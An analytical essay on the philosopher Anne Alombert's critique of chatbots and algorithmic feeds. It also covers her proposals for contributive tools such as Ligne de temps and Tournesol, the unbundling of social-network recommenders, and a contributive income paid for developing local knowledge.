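# Anne Alombert's proposals for contributive technology and a contributive economy

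## Why Alombert wants to change the tools and not only their use

Anne Alombert is a French philosopher who teaches at Université Paris 8 and works on what digital technology does to thought, culture and politics. She argues that the most widely used tools today, social networks and chatbots, weaken abilities people need to think for themselves and live together, and that public policy should favour another kind of tool, which she calls contributive technologies. Their users, like Wikipedia's editors, produce, judge and revise the content together instead of only consuming it. She also proposes a contributive economy, in which automation frees time and society pays people to spend it developing knowledge useful to the place where they live.

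Much of the thinking behind Alombert's proposals comes from Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a French philosopher who held that human memory and thought always depend on technical supports. In 2006 he founded the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI) at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. The institute designs digital tools for cultural and scientific work.

Alombert studied at the École normale supérieure de Lyon and wrote her thesis on the French philosophers Jacques Derrida and Gilbert Simondon. She joined the Conseil national du numérique, France's national digital council, in 2021. Her membership ended in 2025, according to *Anne Alombert*, her Université Paris 8 staff profile. Between 2016 and 2020 she helped design the research programme that Stiegler led in Plaine Commune, north of Paris, according to an older Université Paris 8 profile. That profile lists her work there under Ars Industrialis,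 an association Stiegler co-founded, although the programme belonged to the IRI.

Alombert's books include *Schizophrénie numérique* (2023), on attention and digital media, and *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler* (2025). In *Le capital que je ne suis pas* (2024), which connects the critique of AI to the economic proposal, she and the economist Gaël Giraud warn of an automation of minds and argue for a return to the commons. *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity", 2025) contains her fullest diagnosis of generative AI. She also co-edited the collection *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, which EUR ArTeC (2026) lists as published in December 2025.

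### The pharmakon

In early 2024, French public figures were arguing about how to limit screen time. Residents of one town near Paris had voted to restrict screens in public places, and a former education minister, Najat Vallaud-Belkacem, wanted to ration internet data. Alombert responded in a note for the digital council, *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*. She asked why citizens' behaviour should be controlled before trying to limit the power of the platforms. She criticised persuasive technology, meaning tools designed to influence behaviour. Infinite scrolling, for example, loads the next item without a click, so a user who decides to stop has to resist a design meant to keep them there.

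Alombert's political argument rests on a view of what a tool is. In her February 2025 essay *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, she returns to an Egyptian story about the origin of writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth presents writing, his invention, to King Thamus as a remedy for memory. Living memory is inexact and dies with its owner, whereas a written record lasts. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their own memory and repeat things they have not understood.

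Alombert draws three warnings from the king's reply. Citizens lose the ability to remember. Culture stops developing, because people interpret and alter what they recall for themselves but not what they repeat mechanically. The sophists, who recited speeches for money and could defend either side of a question, gain power over their listeners.

Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison. Following Derrida and Stiegler, Alombert applies the term to every technique that can strengthen a human ability or replace it. According to Alombert (2024), the outcome depends on how people organise and practise the medium.

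Alombert uses Plato's story to ask of any new medium what people stop practising once they have it. The story cannot show that generative AI will do more harm than good, because the technique Thamus feared was writing, which philosophy came to depend on and which Alombert now worries about losing.

### From memory to expression

Alombert argues that people who use chatbots stop practising how to express themselves. She describes this loss with a second term of Stiegler's, proletarianisation. Marx had described how the craftsman's skill passed into the machine. Stiegler extended the idea to any knowledge that a person loses to a machine or procedure and has no way to regain. In *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »* (2025), Alombert argues that the ability to write and speak is now passing into the machine.

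As evidence, she cites a preprint from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. In a later session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and those who had to give up ChatGPT still showed weaker activity. In her article, Alombert writes of "cerebral atrophy", which is too strong because the electrodes measured activity during a task and could not detect a loss of tissue. She was more careful a year later in *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Henri Verdier and Philippe Lemoine, where she granted that the study may not be representative but still concluded that dependence sets in quickly.

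Alombert turns from the individual to culture in the 2025 essay. She argues that people express themselves by drawing on what they remember and imagining an addressee, and that no two do so alike because no two have lived the same life. A language model computes the sequence of signs most likely to answer a request, based on what others have already written, much as a phone completes a message. Unusual expressions are rare in the data, so they drop out. Yet she holds that cultures renew themselves through these expressions, which may take decades to find an audience. Generated text also spreads over the internet and enters the training data of the next models, which then compute probabilities over text that was already probable. The 2024 note calls this "probabilisation au carré" (probability squared) and predicts that it will make content increasingly uniform.

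Lemoine pressed Alombert on the comparison with weather forecasting, which also predicts without understanding everything. Alombert replied that a forecast does not produce the storm, whereas software that predicts the next word also supplies it, and a writer who accepts the suggestion makes the prediction come true. She says the same of recommendation algorithms, which predict what a user will watch and then show it. She sees chatbots as a continuation of social networks, with an economy of attachment succeeding the economy of attention.

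This explains the title of her 2025 book. She uses *bêtise* (stupidity) to mean a collective loss of meaning, produced when insipid content drowns out the rest. She is not calling AI systems stupid, and she told Verdier and Lemoine that asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. Citéphilo's *La bêtise artificielle* (2025), the announcement of a talk on the book, also criticizes the phrase "artificial intelligence" for hiding the companies, infrastructure and business models behind the machines.

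Alombert's diagnosis also covers relations between people. Users are drawn to confide in a chatbot that speaks in the first person, but it mostly reflects them back to themselves. Alombert contrasts it with the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's transitional object, the soft toy that helps an infant bear separation from its mother. She thinks a companion chatbot does the reverse, because it never resists or leaves. She also distinguishes disinformation from distrust. Disinformation can deceive people only if they still believe something. If nobody can tell generated text from human testimony, people may stop believing anything, which makes social exchange difficult even when nobody is lying.

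### Can a probabilistic model produce anything new?

The 2024 note flatly states the central premise that generative models are "incapable" of producing improbable, original or singular content because they compute probable sequences. A page later, Alombert qualifies this. She recalls that certain moves by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, surprised players, and she accepts that automatic generation can produce things nobody has seen, which may feed human creativity. She adds that her worry is mass use in an open environment. The 2025 essay nonetheless returns to the stronger claim that algorithms eliminate all singularity and novelty.

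The inference was doubtful from the start. A model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, given all the text before it, and programs commonly draw at random from the likelier fragments instead of always taking the most likely one. The likely continuation of an unusual beginning may itself be unusual. A long chain of individually plausible steps can also lead to a new result, as it does in most mathematical proofs.

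A counterexample came from mathematics in 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points arranged in a suitable square grid give a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than *n*, and mathematicians generally believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May 2026 (the date given in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*), OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements that beats the grid by a fixed power of *n*. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

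This case bears much more directly on Alombert's premise than AlphaGo does, because AlphaGo was built for one game and this was a general-purpose reasoning model. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Fields medalist Tim Gowers called the solution a milestone and that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto found it exciting in itself. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026), describes how the argument joined algebraic number theory to discrete geometry. It also reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks the model succeeded by persisting with approaches that people would have judged not worth their time. Bloom stressed that human researchers still took part in the work.

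The disproof counts as novelty by Alombert's own test, so the strong premise is false. She wrote in 2025 that true invention departs from the norm and from majority opinion, and the disproof went against what nearly everyone in the field believed. In the conversation published on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after the announcement, she gave a new mathematical theorem as an example of the singular events that send a field down a new path.

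She could still answer that mathematics is a special case because anyone competent can check a proof, while no such procedure settles whether a style of painting is worth pursuing. But French philosophers disagree with her even about the arts. J. Gabaret, whose book on AI art was reviewed in La Vie des idées in April 2026, accepts that a gap remains between machine and artist but treats it as a sign of a distinct kind of creativity, with "mediated intentions" and a "stylistics of failures" in place of a personal style. Gabaret's proposal offers a way to classify such works but doesn't settle how good they are.

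### Do texts grow more alike?

A system that can produce a new theorem may still make millions of emails sound the same. The claim about uniformity therefore needs its own evidence, and Alombert's case for it is stronger.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could request one idea from a language model, some up to five, and some had no help. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. Alombert's account, in which delegation impoverishes everyone, does not quite predict this combination of individual gain and collective loss.

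*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote on cultural subjects with and without automatic suggestions. With the suggestions on, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. This comes close to the mechanism Alombert describes, in which writers conform to a prediction by accepting it.

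In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words whose frequency had suddenly increased. They estimated that language models had helped to write at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024. Alombert mentions findings of this kind and concludes that we will all end up writing, speaking and thinking like ChatGPT. The findings give some support to her claim about writing, but the spread of certain words is little evidence of whether researchers' ideas have become less varied.

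The feedback loop through training data is weaker than Alombert suggests. In the 2026 conversation, she cites a *Nature* paper for the claim that quality falls when models train on generated content. She calls the effect "model autophagy disorder", a name from an earlier paper on image generators. In the *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, had it write the training text for a successor, and repeated this. Rare content disappeared first, and later models began to produce repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data.

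In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied to an earlier version of that work. When they added generated data to the original data instead of replacing the original, the error no longer grew without limit. The web seems closer to their set-up, since old human texts remain when new machine texts appear, and developers can choose what to train on. Collapse is then a risk of careless training rather than a consequence of generation itself. Some variety can still be lost when the error is bounded, so a milder form of her cultural worry remains, as does the more ordinary problem that readers must find good texts among many bad ones.

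### Where the fault lies

Alombert's conclusion is more moderate than her premise. In a passage of the 2025 book that Lemoine read back to her, she writes that artificial stupidity arises because near-monopolies have taken exclusive control of algorithms, which do not necessarily cause it themselves. In the 2025 essay, she names political choices, business models and technical functions as the things to change.

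This is in tension with the claim that probabilistic models cannot produce anything new. If computation itself eliminated novelty, a change of owner would not help. Alombert could drop that premise without losing much, and her conclusion would be easier to defend.

Ownership cannot be the whole explanation either. A free, public chatbot that everyone used to write their letters would also pull their style towards a common pattern. Alombert partly allows for this. When Lemoine asked whether AI could exist in a quite different way, she said yes, but not generative AI as we know it. She prefers small, specialised models, trained on controlled data and adapted to local needs, for tasks that people have decided together to automate. She would also stop chatbots from saying "I", which she considers a deceptive design.

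Alombert's clearest example is a tool she helped develop with colleagues in information science and a programmer. It transcribes the sound of online videos so that researchers can search them by keyword, and each result links to the moment when the speaker uses the word. The tool uses the same general kind of machine learning as a chatbot, but its users have to listen to the recordings and judge for themselves, whereas a chatbot gives them a ready-made answer, often without sources. Students can also use a chatbot actively, for example to prepare for an examination, and when Verdier raised this, Alombert agreed that teachers should encourage it. But she argues that such use depends on the student's resolve, whereas the search tool doesn't offer the shortcut.

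## How the tools for annotation, debate and recommendation work

Alombert takes the terms "contributive technologies" and "hermeneutic web" from Stiegler to describe the tools she wants. In *De l’« ère post-média » à l’« ère post-vérité », et au-delà ?* (2023), she defines contributive technologies as digital tools that let people form groups of peers, share knowledge and debate, instead of capturing their attention. The hermeneutic web, from the Greek for interpretation, means online tools that do not rely on statistical calculation alone and leave room for users' interpretations. In 2023 she presented it as a set of design principles that no existing product embodied. In 2025 she described both Wikipedia and the video recommendation site Tournesol as contributive and hermeneutic.

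Persuasive tools work by conditioning users. A notification or a new video prompts a reaction, the company records it, and software uses the record to choose the next prompt. Alombert objects that this loop leaves people no time to think and do something else. In a contributive tool, the user has to write a comment, compare two videos or defend an edit before the software has anything to work with. Letting people publish is not enough to make a tool contributive. Anyone can post on Facebook, but users can view or like a post without giving a reason.

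### Annotating a film

Ligne de temps ("timeline") is film-analysis software that Stiegler developed at the IRI. It breaks a film into shots, so that a user can isolate images and sounds and see how the editor joined them. The user can also attach a comment or keyword to an exact moment. These notes form an index to the film, which other people can search or compare with their own.

Stiegler's case for the software, as Alombert retells it, starts by comparing reading a text with watching a broadcast. Readers set their own pace, and if they doubt an argument, they can go back and check it against what the author promised at the start. They have also learned to write, so they can answer one text with another. Early television viewers could not control the programme's speed or watch it again, and few of them knew how to frame a shot or edit a sequence. Stiegler called their condition "symbolic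 misery". Software that stops the film and shows the cuts lets viewers examine it much as readers examine a text.

Part of this argument is dated, because anyone can now pause and replay a video, and millions of people film and edit on their phones without becoming noticeably harder to fool. Alombert's claim is more convincing if narrowed to say that people need a habit of analysis as well as the equipment. She wants schools to teach this habit through media education. She points out that YouTube puts comments below the video instead of along its timeline. Commenters can type a time that becomes a link, but they cannot sort remarks by category or set two readings of the same shot side by side. A group that agrees on its categories can do both in Ligne de temps. Alombert reports no test of whether people who annotate a film judge it better than people who only watch it.

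### A platform for local debate

In 2018 the IRI planned to extend annotation from films to the public affairs of a district, Plaine Commune. In its *Rapport d'activités 2017/2018 Territoire Apprenant Contributif*, Giacomo Gilmozzi, Olivier Landau and Vincent Puig describe a platform they proposed to build for the district with the telecoms company Orange. Residents would annotate documents and file their remarks under shared categories. An algorithm would analyse the annotations to recommend material and bring together people with similar interpretations.

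This network would connect groups, which would then argue with one another, rather than connecting individuals according to their profiles as Facebook does. Their debates would lead to published conclusions, for instance on which local projects deserve the label "contributive" and how to measure their value to the area.

The plan has four technical layers. The first holds groups, recommendations and debates. The second is an interface for managing groups and annotations. The third contains specialist tools, such as software for modelling buildings or administering the proposed contributive income. The fourth gives access to data from the web, the local authority and the universities, as well as to residents' own data, which would stay in decentralised storage. The IRI was already working with Hypothes.is, an open-source program for annotating web pages, and had begun a deployment study.

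Stiegler and his colleagues later stated the principle more sharply in a passage of *Bifurquer* (2020) that Alombert quotes. They ask designers to leave "incalculable" fields in data structures for interpretation and deliberation, and to write algorithms that assist both.

Taken literally, this conflicts with the 2018 plan, in which an algorithm runs calculations on the annotations. A language model can now also summarise, classify and score any free-text comment, so leaving a field open no longer prevents calculation. The idea works better as a rule that software may sort the remarks and suggest which groups should meet, but only the participants may draw conclusions from the remarks.

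### Wikipedia and ChatGPT

Wikipedia already works in roughly this way. Contributors write and correct articles, argue about them on public discussion pages and settle disputes under published rules. Alombert argues that readers can trust the result because it has survived controversy among peers, and that it can improve because anyone can reopen a dispute. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, cannot inspect the model or change how it works, and no community has debated its answers.

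Alombert admits that Wikipedia has many problems, but "certified by peers" still overstates how its content is checked. Most edits appear immediately, and other volunteers check them later only if they notice them. These volunteers need no expertise and mainly check whether a reliable published source supports the statement. Wikipedia's advantage is that readers can see the sources, the earlier versions and the editors' arguments about the text. Chatbots that search the web now give sources too, but they still don't let one reader's correction improve the answer for the next.

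In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. Editors also have to remove machine-written articles. In August 2025 the English edition adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete such articles if they show clear signs that nobody reviewed them. The community could protect its editing process this way, but it has no control over the companies that use its work and draw readers away.

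### How Tournesol ranks videos

An association led by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang runs Tournesol ("sunflower"), which recommends YouTube videos that volunteers rate highly, even if few people have clicked on them. The volunteers rate videos by comparing them, although Alombert describes this as voting. A contributor picks any two videos and moves a slider, which runs from −10 to 10, towards the one they would recommend more widely.

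Contributors can also compare the pair on particular criteria. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* mentions reliability, clarity and importance. As Hoang, Faucon, Jungo and colleagues explain in *Tournesol* (2021), the software scores each criterion separately, and visitors choose how much each one counts in their own recommendations.

Next, software computes scores from each contributor's comparisons, much as chess players are rated from the results of their games. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software looks for the video scores whose differences best fit that person's comparisons. If *d* is the difference between two videos' scores, the formula implies an average slider answer of 10 × (coth *d* − 1/*d*), where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. A difference of 1 then corresponds to an answer of about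 3, and a difference of 3 to an answer of about 7. The curve approaches 10 but never reaches it, so a single answer of 10 would imply an infinite difference if the software did not penalize large scores.

People use the slider differently, and some compare only excellent videos. The software therefore adjusts each person's scores to those of the 100 most active contributors who have a minimum level of trust, using videos that they and those contributors have both judged. It also moves the zero point, because contributors mostly choose good videos to compare. The team assumes only 15 per cent of the rated videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video.

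The software then has to combine many people's scores into one. An average would be easy to attack. In an invented example, five people give a video scores of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and hostile accounts then add scores of −100. The last row of the table shows a second invented video, which three people love and two detest. The final column gives the lowest score with at least a fifth of all the scores at or below it.

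| Invented scores | Mean | Median | Lowest-fifth mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| The same, plus one −100 | 25 | 47.5 | 40 |
| The same, plus two −100s | 7 | 45 | −100 |
| 90, 90, 90, −60, −60 | 30 | 90 | −60 |

One hostile score halves the mean but hardly moves the median, the middle value. However, the median would rank the divisive video far above the one that everybody quite likes, so Tournesol uses a version of the lowest-fifth mark, with an added pull towards zero. This favours videos that few contributors dislike, but the lowest-fifth mark is more sensitive to hostile scores than the median, and two among seven are enough to lower it sharply.

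Tournesol must therefore defend against hostile accounts mainly by limiting their votes. It trusts an account if its owner confirms an email address from a domain where one person cannot easily open many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's. An address from a free provider such as Proton earns no trust by itself. Trusted members can pass on part of their trust by vouching for other people. A member's vouching can add at most four times the member's own trust across the network, however many accounts they vouch for.

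Untrusted accounts still have some voting power, but on each video the software limits their combined power to two full votes plus a tenth of the trusted total. If 30 fully trusted people have publicly rated a video, a thousand fake accounts share at most five votes. If only three have, the fake accounts can share up to 2.3 votes, more than two-fifths of the total. With everyone's individual scores fixed, one full vote can move a video's final score by at most ten points on the displayed scale of −100 to 100, so the fake accounts could shift the score of the video with three trusted raters by up to 23 points. When Hoang and colleagues simulated attacks, they found that strict limits protect the ranking but make it less accurate when most users are honest.

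### Too few contributors?

By September 2024, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, according to Hoang and colleagues. On average, each user made about 19 comparisons and each video appeared in about 11. Tournesol updated its browser extension in May 2026 and was still appealing for "a very large panel of citizens". An undated count on Mozilla's site lists 1,916 Firefox users for the extension. According to YouTube's own figures from 2025, the site receives about 20 million new videos a day.

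A small minority of contributors can serve Wikipedia's vast readership because one good article on photosynthesis serves everyone who looks it up. A recommender that relies on people's ratings is more limited, since it can recommend almost no videos if almost none have been rated. Hoang and colleagues suggest software that would use a person's existing ratings to predict how they would rate other videos. This would let the recommender cover more videos, but it would also bring back the prediction of preferences that Alombert wants human judgement to replace.

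In her 2024 note, Alombert imagines many specialised recommenders instead of a single general one. Jazz musicians could rate jazz recordings, and journalists could assess videos as part of their job. A few dozen knowledgeable people can cover a narrow field, but they would need time to do it, and the contributive economy is partly a proposal to pay for that time.

A small group of users may also not represent the public. Email checks and vouching make it likely that accounts belong to different people, but they do not make the group representative. The shifted zero point corrects for which videos people rate, not for who rates them. Hoang and colleagues did not formally survey users and report only that several active ones noticed an improvement when the new scoring began. They did not measure whether people who follow the recommendations watch differently or learn more.

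### Choosing who recommends

Two social networks, Bluesky and Mastodon, already let users decide how to sort the posts they see. On Bluesky, an outside service can run a feed by sending the app an ordered list of posts to display when a user opens it. Skyfeed, a separate tool, lets people build such feeds without programming. Mastodon consists of many independently run servers. By default it shows posts from the accounts a user follows in chronological order, but users can change the display with other apps. Alombert cites both networks as proof that the company that hosts the posts need not also rank them. She distinguishes them from contributive recommendation proper, in which peers assess the content together.

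Political parties, newspapers, universities and associations could each offer a recommender with published criteria. Users would choose between them as they choose between *Le Figaro*, a conservative daily, and *L'Humanité*, which has its roots in the Communist Party. They might choose whatever confirms their views, although newspaper readers can take both papers. Alombert replies that newspaper readers also know who is speaking and read accordingly, whereas the criteria of today's feeds are hidden.

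The reply deals with hidden influence better than with isolation. A person who knowingly reads only one side is still cut off from other views, and in 2023 Alombert herself criticised "filter bubbles" for preventing debate. Tournesol's scoring offers a partial remedy because it favours videos that people with different views all find acceptable, but a party would have no reason to adopt it for its own recommender. The planned debate platform would bring people from different sides into contact, but only if they agreed to take part.

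### Unbundling the networks

These choices mean little while most people use networks that rank posts themselves. Alombert therefore proposed in March 2024 that the law should unbundle these networks by requiring Facebook, TikTok and X to let outside services perform functions such as recommendation and moderation on their platforms. Users would choose among the providers. She takes the idea from Maria Luisa Stasi of Article 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression. Alombert adds her own argument that social networks have no right to impose an editorial line through their algorithms, because they deny that they are publishers.

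Her precedent is the French telephone network. France Télécom owned the copper lines between local exchanges and people's homes, and after a long fight regulators made it open them to competitors, who paid to use the lines for their own services. Alombert accepts that social networks might also be compensated. Companies and regulators would negotiate prices low enough for small providers, and an independent authority, subject to the courts, would set proportionate terms. She suggests that the networks might even gain, because they would have less responsibility and a reason to find income other than targeted advertising.

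Unbundling a social network poses a greater privacy risk than unbundling a telephone network, because a social network holds personal data about millions of people and their friends, while a copper line carries one household's calls. Cambridge Analytica, which Alombert cites in criticizing the platforms, obtained its data through an outside app that Facebook had allowed in. Unbundling would therefore need strict limits on what data a recommender can access. Tournesol suggests that this is possible, since it publishes scores for videos, not users, and can recommend videos to people who have no account.

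Alombert herself raises the further objection that the newcomers might copy the engagement model. She answers that governments should penalise business models that extract data and attention, and should support recommenders run by universities and non-profit groups. This would help, but much of the benefit would then come from the penalties rather than from unbundling. A regulator able to punish a newcomer for ranking by engagement could punish TikTok for it directly. Unbundling adds the chance for somebody other than the platform or the state to decide what a good recommendation is.

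European law does not go this far, since neither the Digital Services Act nor the Digital Markets Act obliges a social network to accept an outside recommender. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria of their recommender systems. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user, but the platform itself designs that option. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with competitors that ask, and it required the European Commission to consider by May 2026 whether to extend this duty to social networks. Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, comes somewhat closer, since it requires social networks to let users share their data with other services through open protocols.

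Alombert wants such rules to come before limits on users, although she grants that limits can help in some situations. Australia chose the opposite order and in December 2025 barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social networks. The rules Alombert prefers would cover adults too, but they rely on people making a choice, and a platform's design can undermine even a legal right to choose. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop resetting Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed after they had switched it off. Alombert would let anyone who likes TikTok's own algorithm keep it. Her account of persuasive design implies that many people would keep it without deciding to, so the law would also have to set which feed a new user sees first.

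## How a contributive economy would pay for knowledge

People who rate recordings for others or debate their district's plans need time to learn and take part. The IRI's 2018 report proposes a way to pay for that time, and Alombert wrote its chapter on capacitation, the development of knowledge that a person can practise, share and change. She contrasts capacitation with training in a skill ("compétence") that someone else has set in advance. A garage employee who can only replace a faulty part has a skill. Street mechanics who can repair the part, or convert a petrol engine to an electric one, have knowledge, because they can adapt their methods to new problems and teach others the changes.

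Alombert accepts that knowledge includes much routine. She quotes Stiegler on the violinist, who practises until the movements are automatic and becomes an artist by playing something that does not follow from those habits. Stiegler calls this work ("travail") and distinguishes it from employment ("emploi"), in which a person follows set procedures under a contract for an income. Raising a child is work in this sense, though the parent is not employed to do it. A call-centre agent reading from a script does little such work, but even that agent learns how to calm an angry caller, so the distinction applies better to tasks than to whole jobs.

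### One person's year

Under this model, the labour time saved by automation would give people time to develop knowledge rather than leave them unemployed. Society would pay them a contributive income while they do this in workshops with other residents, professionals and researchers. To renew their right to the income, they would have to take intermittent jobs in which others benefit from what they have learned. Only approved organisations could offer these jobs. Local citizens' assemblies would approve an organisation if it brought the area a lasting benefit and its jobs let people use and change their knowledge. New indicators would measure what each activity added.

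Alombert and Olivier Landau, then the IRI's president, borrow the alternation from the French unemployment scheme for performing artists and technicians. The scheme began in 1936 in the film industry, which hires crews for one project at a time. A dancer with 507 hours of paid work in a year can draw unemployment benefit between contracts, and Alombert points out that dancers use this time to train. Landau also sees the 507 hours as certification of this training, presumably because companies would not keep hiring a dancer who had stopped practising.

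In the artists' scheme, however, people must work 507 hours before they receive the income. In the contributive model, as the IRI economist Clément Morlat describes it, a person starts with a paid period of capacitation, which leads to a job, and the job renews the right to the income. This order suits the people Stiegler wanted to reach. In an interview for Visions solidaires pour demain's *Les Territoires apprenants contributifs*, he named young people without qualifications, isolated mothers and the unemployed, many of whom would struggle to find 507 hours of work first.

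Landau gives no amount for the income, so every figure in this example is invented except the 507-hour threshold. A street mechanic receives €300 a week for 37½ weeks in a workshop on electric conversion, or €11,250 in total. An approved garage then employs him for 14½ weeks at 35 hours a week, just over the threshold, and pays him €13 an hour, or about €6,600. His gross income for the year is about €17,850, and he can return to the workshop. If the garage can offer only 400 hours, he loses about €1,400 in wages and also next year's €11,250.

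At this rate, the programme's whole annual budget, which Stiegler put at €700,000, would support 62 people. He told Visions solidaires pour demain that the income would require more money and an act of Parliament. Morlat wanted employers to pay the wages, and all the organisations in the scheme to share the cost of the income through a new fund, agency or mutual society.

The artists' scheme is a discouraging financial precedent. In the 2010s, France's audit court put the scheme's deficit at about a billion euros a year. Other private-sector workers and their employers covered it through their contributions. If every sector joined a similar scheme, there would be nobody outside it to cover the shortfall.

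### Why not a basic income?

A universal basic income would not depend on hours worked, approvals or indicators. Landau discusses supporters such as André Gorz and Toni Negri, theorists of "immaterial" work who argue that people now produce wealth together, so each person's share is impossible to measure. Landau prefers alternation because many programmers already live that way and it preserves some of their autonomy.

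An overview published by Attac, a French association critical of financial globalisation, reports a stronger argument, that an unconditional income conflicts with society's need to validate what it pays for. In the same overview, Stéphanie Treillet objects to paying for activities that neither buyers nor taxpayers fund, and warns that a basic income would threaten women's autonomy.

The contributive income partly meets the demand for validation, since assemblies would approve the jobs that renew the income. The warning about women also applies to it. In one of Alombert's examples, mothers receive the income to study children's food and screen use with specialists, and then lead groups for other mothers. This could tie women more closely to childcare unless fathers took part equally. The overview itself favors shorter working hours for everyone, which would also share out the time that automation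 saves and let people use it as they liked.

### Can anyone measure negentropy?

The IRI's standard of value is negentropy, the tendency to produce organisation, diversity and novelty. The idea comes from physics, where entropy is roughly a measure of disorder and increases in any isolated system. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger used negative entropy to explain how living things resist this increase locally and temporarily. Alombert extends the idea to society. People who practise a form of knowledge organise themselves around common rules and produce diversity when they change those rules.

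Physicists can measure entropy, but there is no agreed unit for a neighbourhood's knowledge. Claude Shannon's formula from information theory, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each type in a population, is an obvious candidate, but it gives a more diverse district higher entropy, while the IRI counts diversity as negentropy. If four trades each employ a quarter of a district's workers, *H* is 2 bits. If one trade employs 97 per cent and the other three employ 1 per cent each, *H* is about 0.24. The report also cites the work of Francis Bailly, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, who developed a separate concept of anti-entropy for living organisms. Their concept avoids the contradiction but doesn't give an assembly a way to score a mechanics' workshop.

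Organisation and novelty are not always good. A gang that invents a new kind of fraud, for example, has both. The IRI's definition avoids this problem by referring to a system that preserves itself or changes "towards an improvement", but somebody must then decide what counts as an improvement before anyone can measure negentropy.

Morlat's proposal is more practical because it doesn't rely on a single number. He designed linked balance sheets for the territory and for each activity, with social, economic and environmental sections. The balance sheets contain descriptions and non-monetary indicators, and separate accounts record the money.

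| Balance sheet | Assets (resources to use) | Liabilities (capital to maintain) |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Access to useful knowledge ("negentropy") | The process that creates and organises knowledge ("anti-entropy") |
| Each activity | Results that people find useful ("functionalities") | Access to the necessary knowledge ("negentropy") |

Access to knowledge appears on both sheets because each activity has to maintain something that the rest of the territory can use. In Morlat's example, a building firm invites residents and local organisations to discuss its trade, and a health organisation's contribution leads to new knowledge about indoor air. A social landlord that missed the discussion learns of this knowledge from the health organisation and improves its housing. Two regional bodies coordinate their policies on renovation and health, the market changes, and the building firm wins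 contracts. It would be hard to prove that the contracts resulted from the first discussion.

Morlat thought existing indicators of corporate responsibility could guide investment in a single project but were poorly suited to guiding cooperation between many projects. He wanted participants to propose and debate new indicators on the planned platform. In its report on 2019, the IRI (2020) said it still had no indicators for the economic effects of practising knowledge, but it had started a directory of indicators that local organisations already used.

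That report also lists the possible benefits of teaching people to insulate buildings: work for builders, lower heating costs for tenants, higher property values, fewer unpaid energy bills and less carbon dioxide. All of these are measurable in ordinary units, and an assembly could weigh them without a theory of negentropy.

The evidence that knowledge makes a place resilient is also weaker than the IRI suggests. Its 2018 and 2020 reports both cite the economist Amartya Sen, who found that men in Harlem had higher incomes than men in Bangladesh but worse chances of survival. In 2020 the IRI attributed this to the Bangladeshis' "capabilities", which it equated with knowledge in a very broad sense, social relations and possibilities for action. But the 2018 report had listed crime, medical care and attention to health among the causes. Sen's comparison therefore supports spending on clinics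 at least as well as it supports spending on workshops.

### From a district to a world programme

*Bifurquer* (2020), which Stiegler wrote with Alombert and others in the Internation collective, turned the local plan into an international programme. The group presented its proposals in Geneva in January 2020, with a letter to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and asked the United Nations to invite bids for funded experiments in every region of the world. The book's third chapter sets out the contributive economy. The group thought the fight against entropy had to suit each locality, so it wanted to begin with local activities and work up through regions and industries to national economies.

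In *Le capital que je ne suis pas !* (2024), Alombert and Giraud argue that capitalism first took over natural resources that people had held in common and now does the same to human knowledge, by collecting it as data and turning it into standardised automatic procedures. They suggest that large generative AI companies, which profit from this collective knowledge, should pay into a common fund. In a 2026 conversation published with colleagues, Alombert explained that the fund would be under democratic control and would avoid the difficulty of paying every author individually. It would finance good content, contributive platforms and collaborative algorithms.

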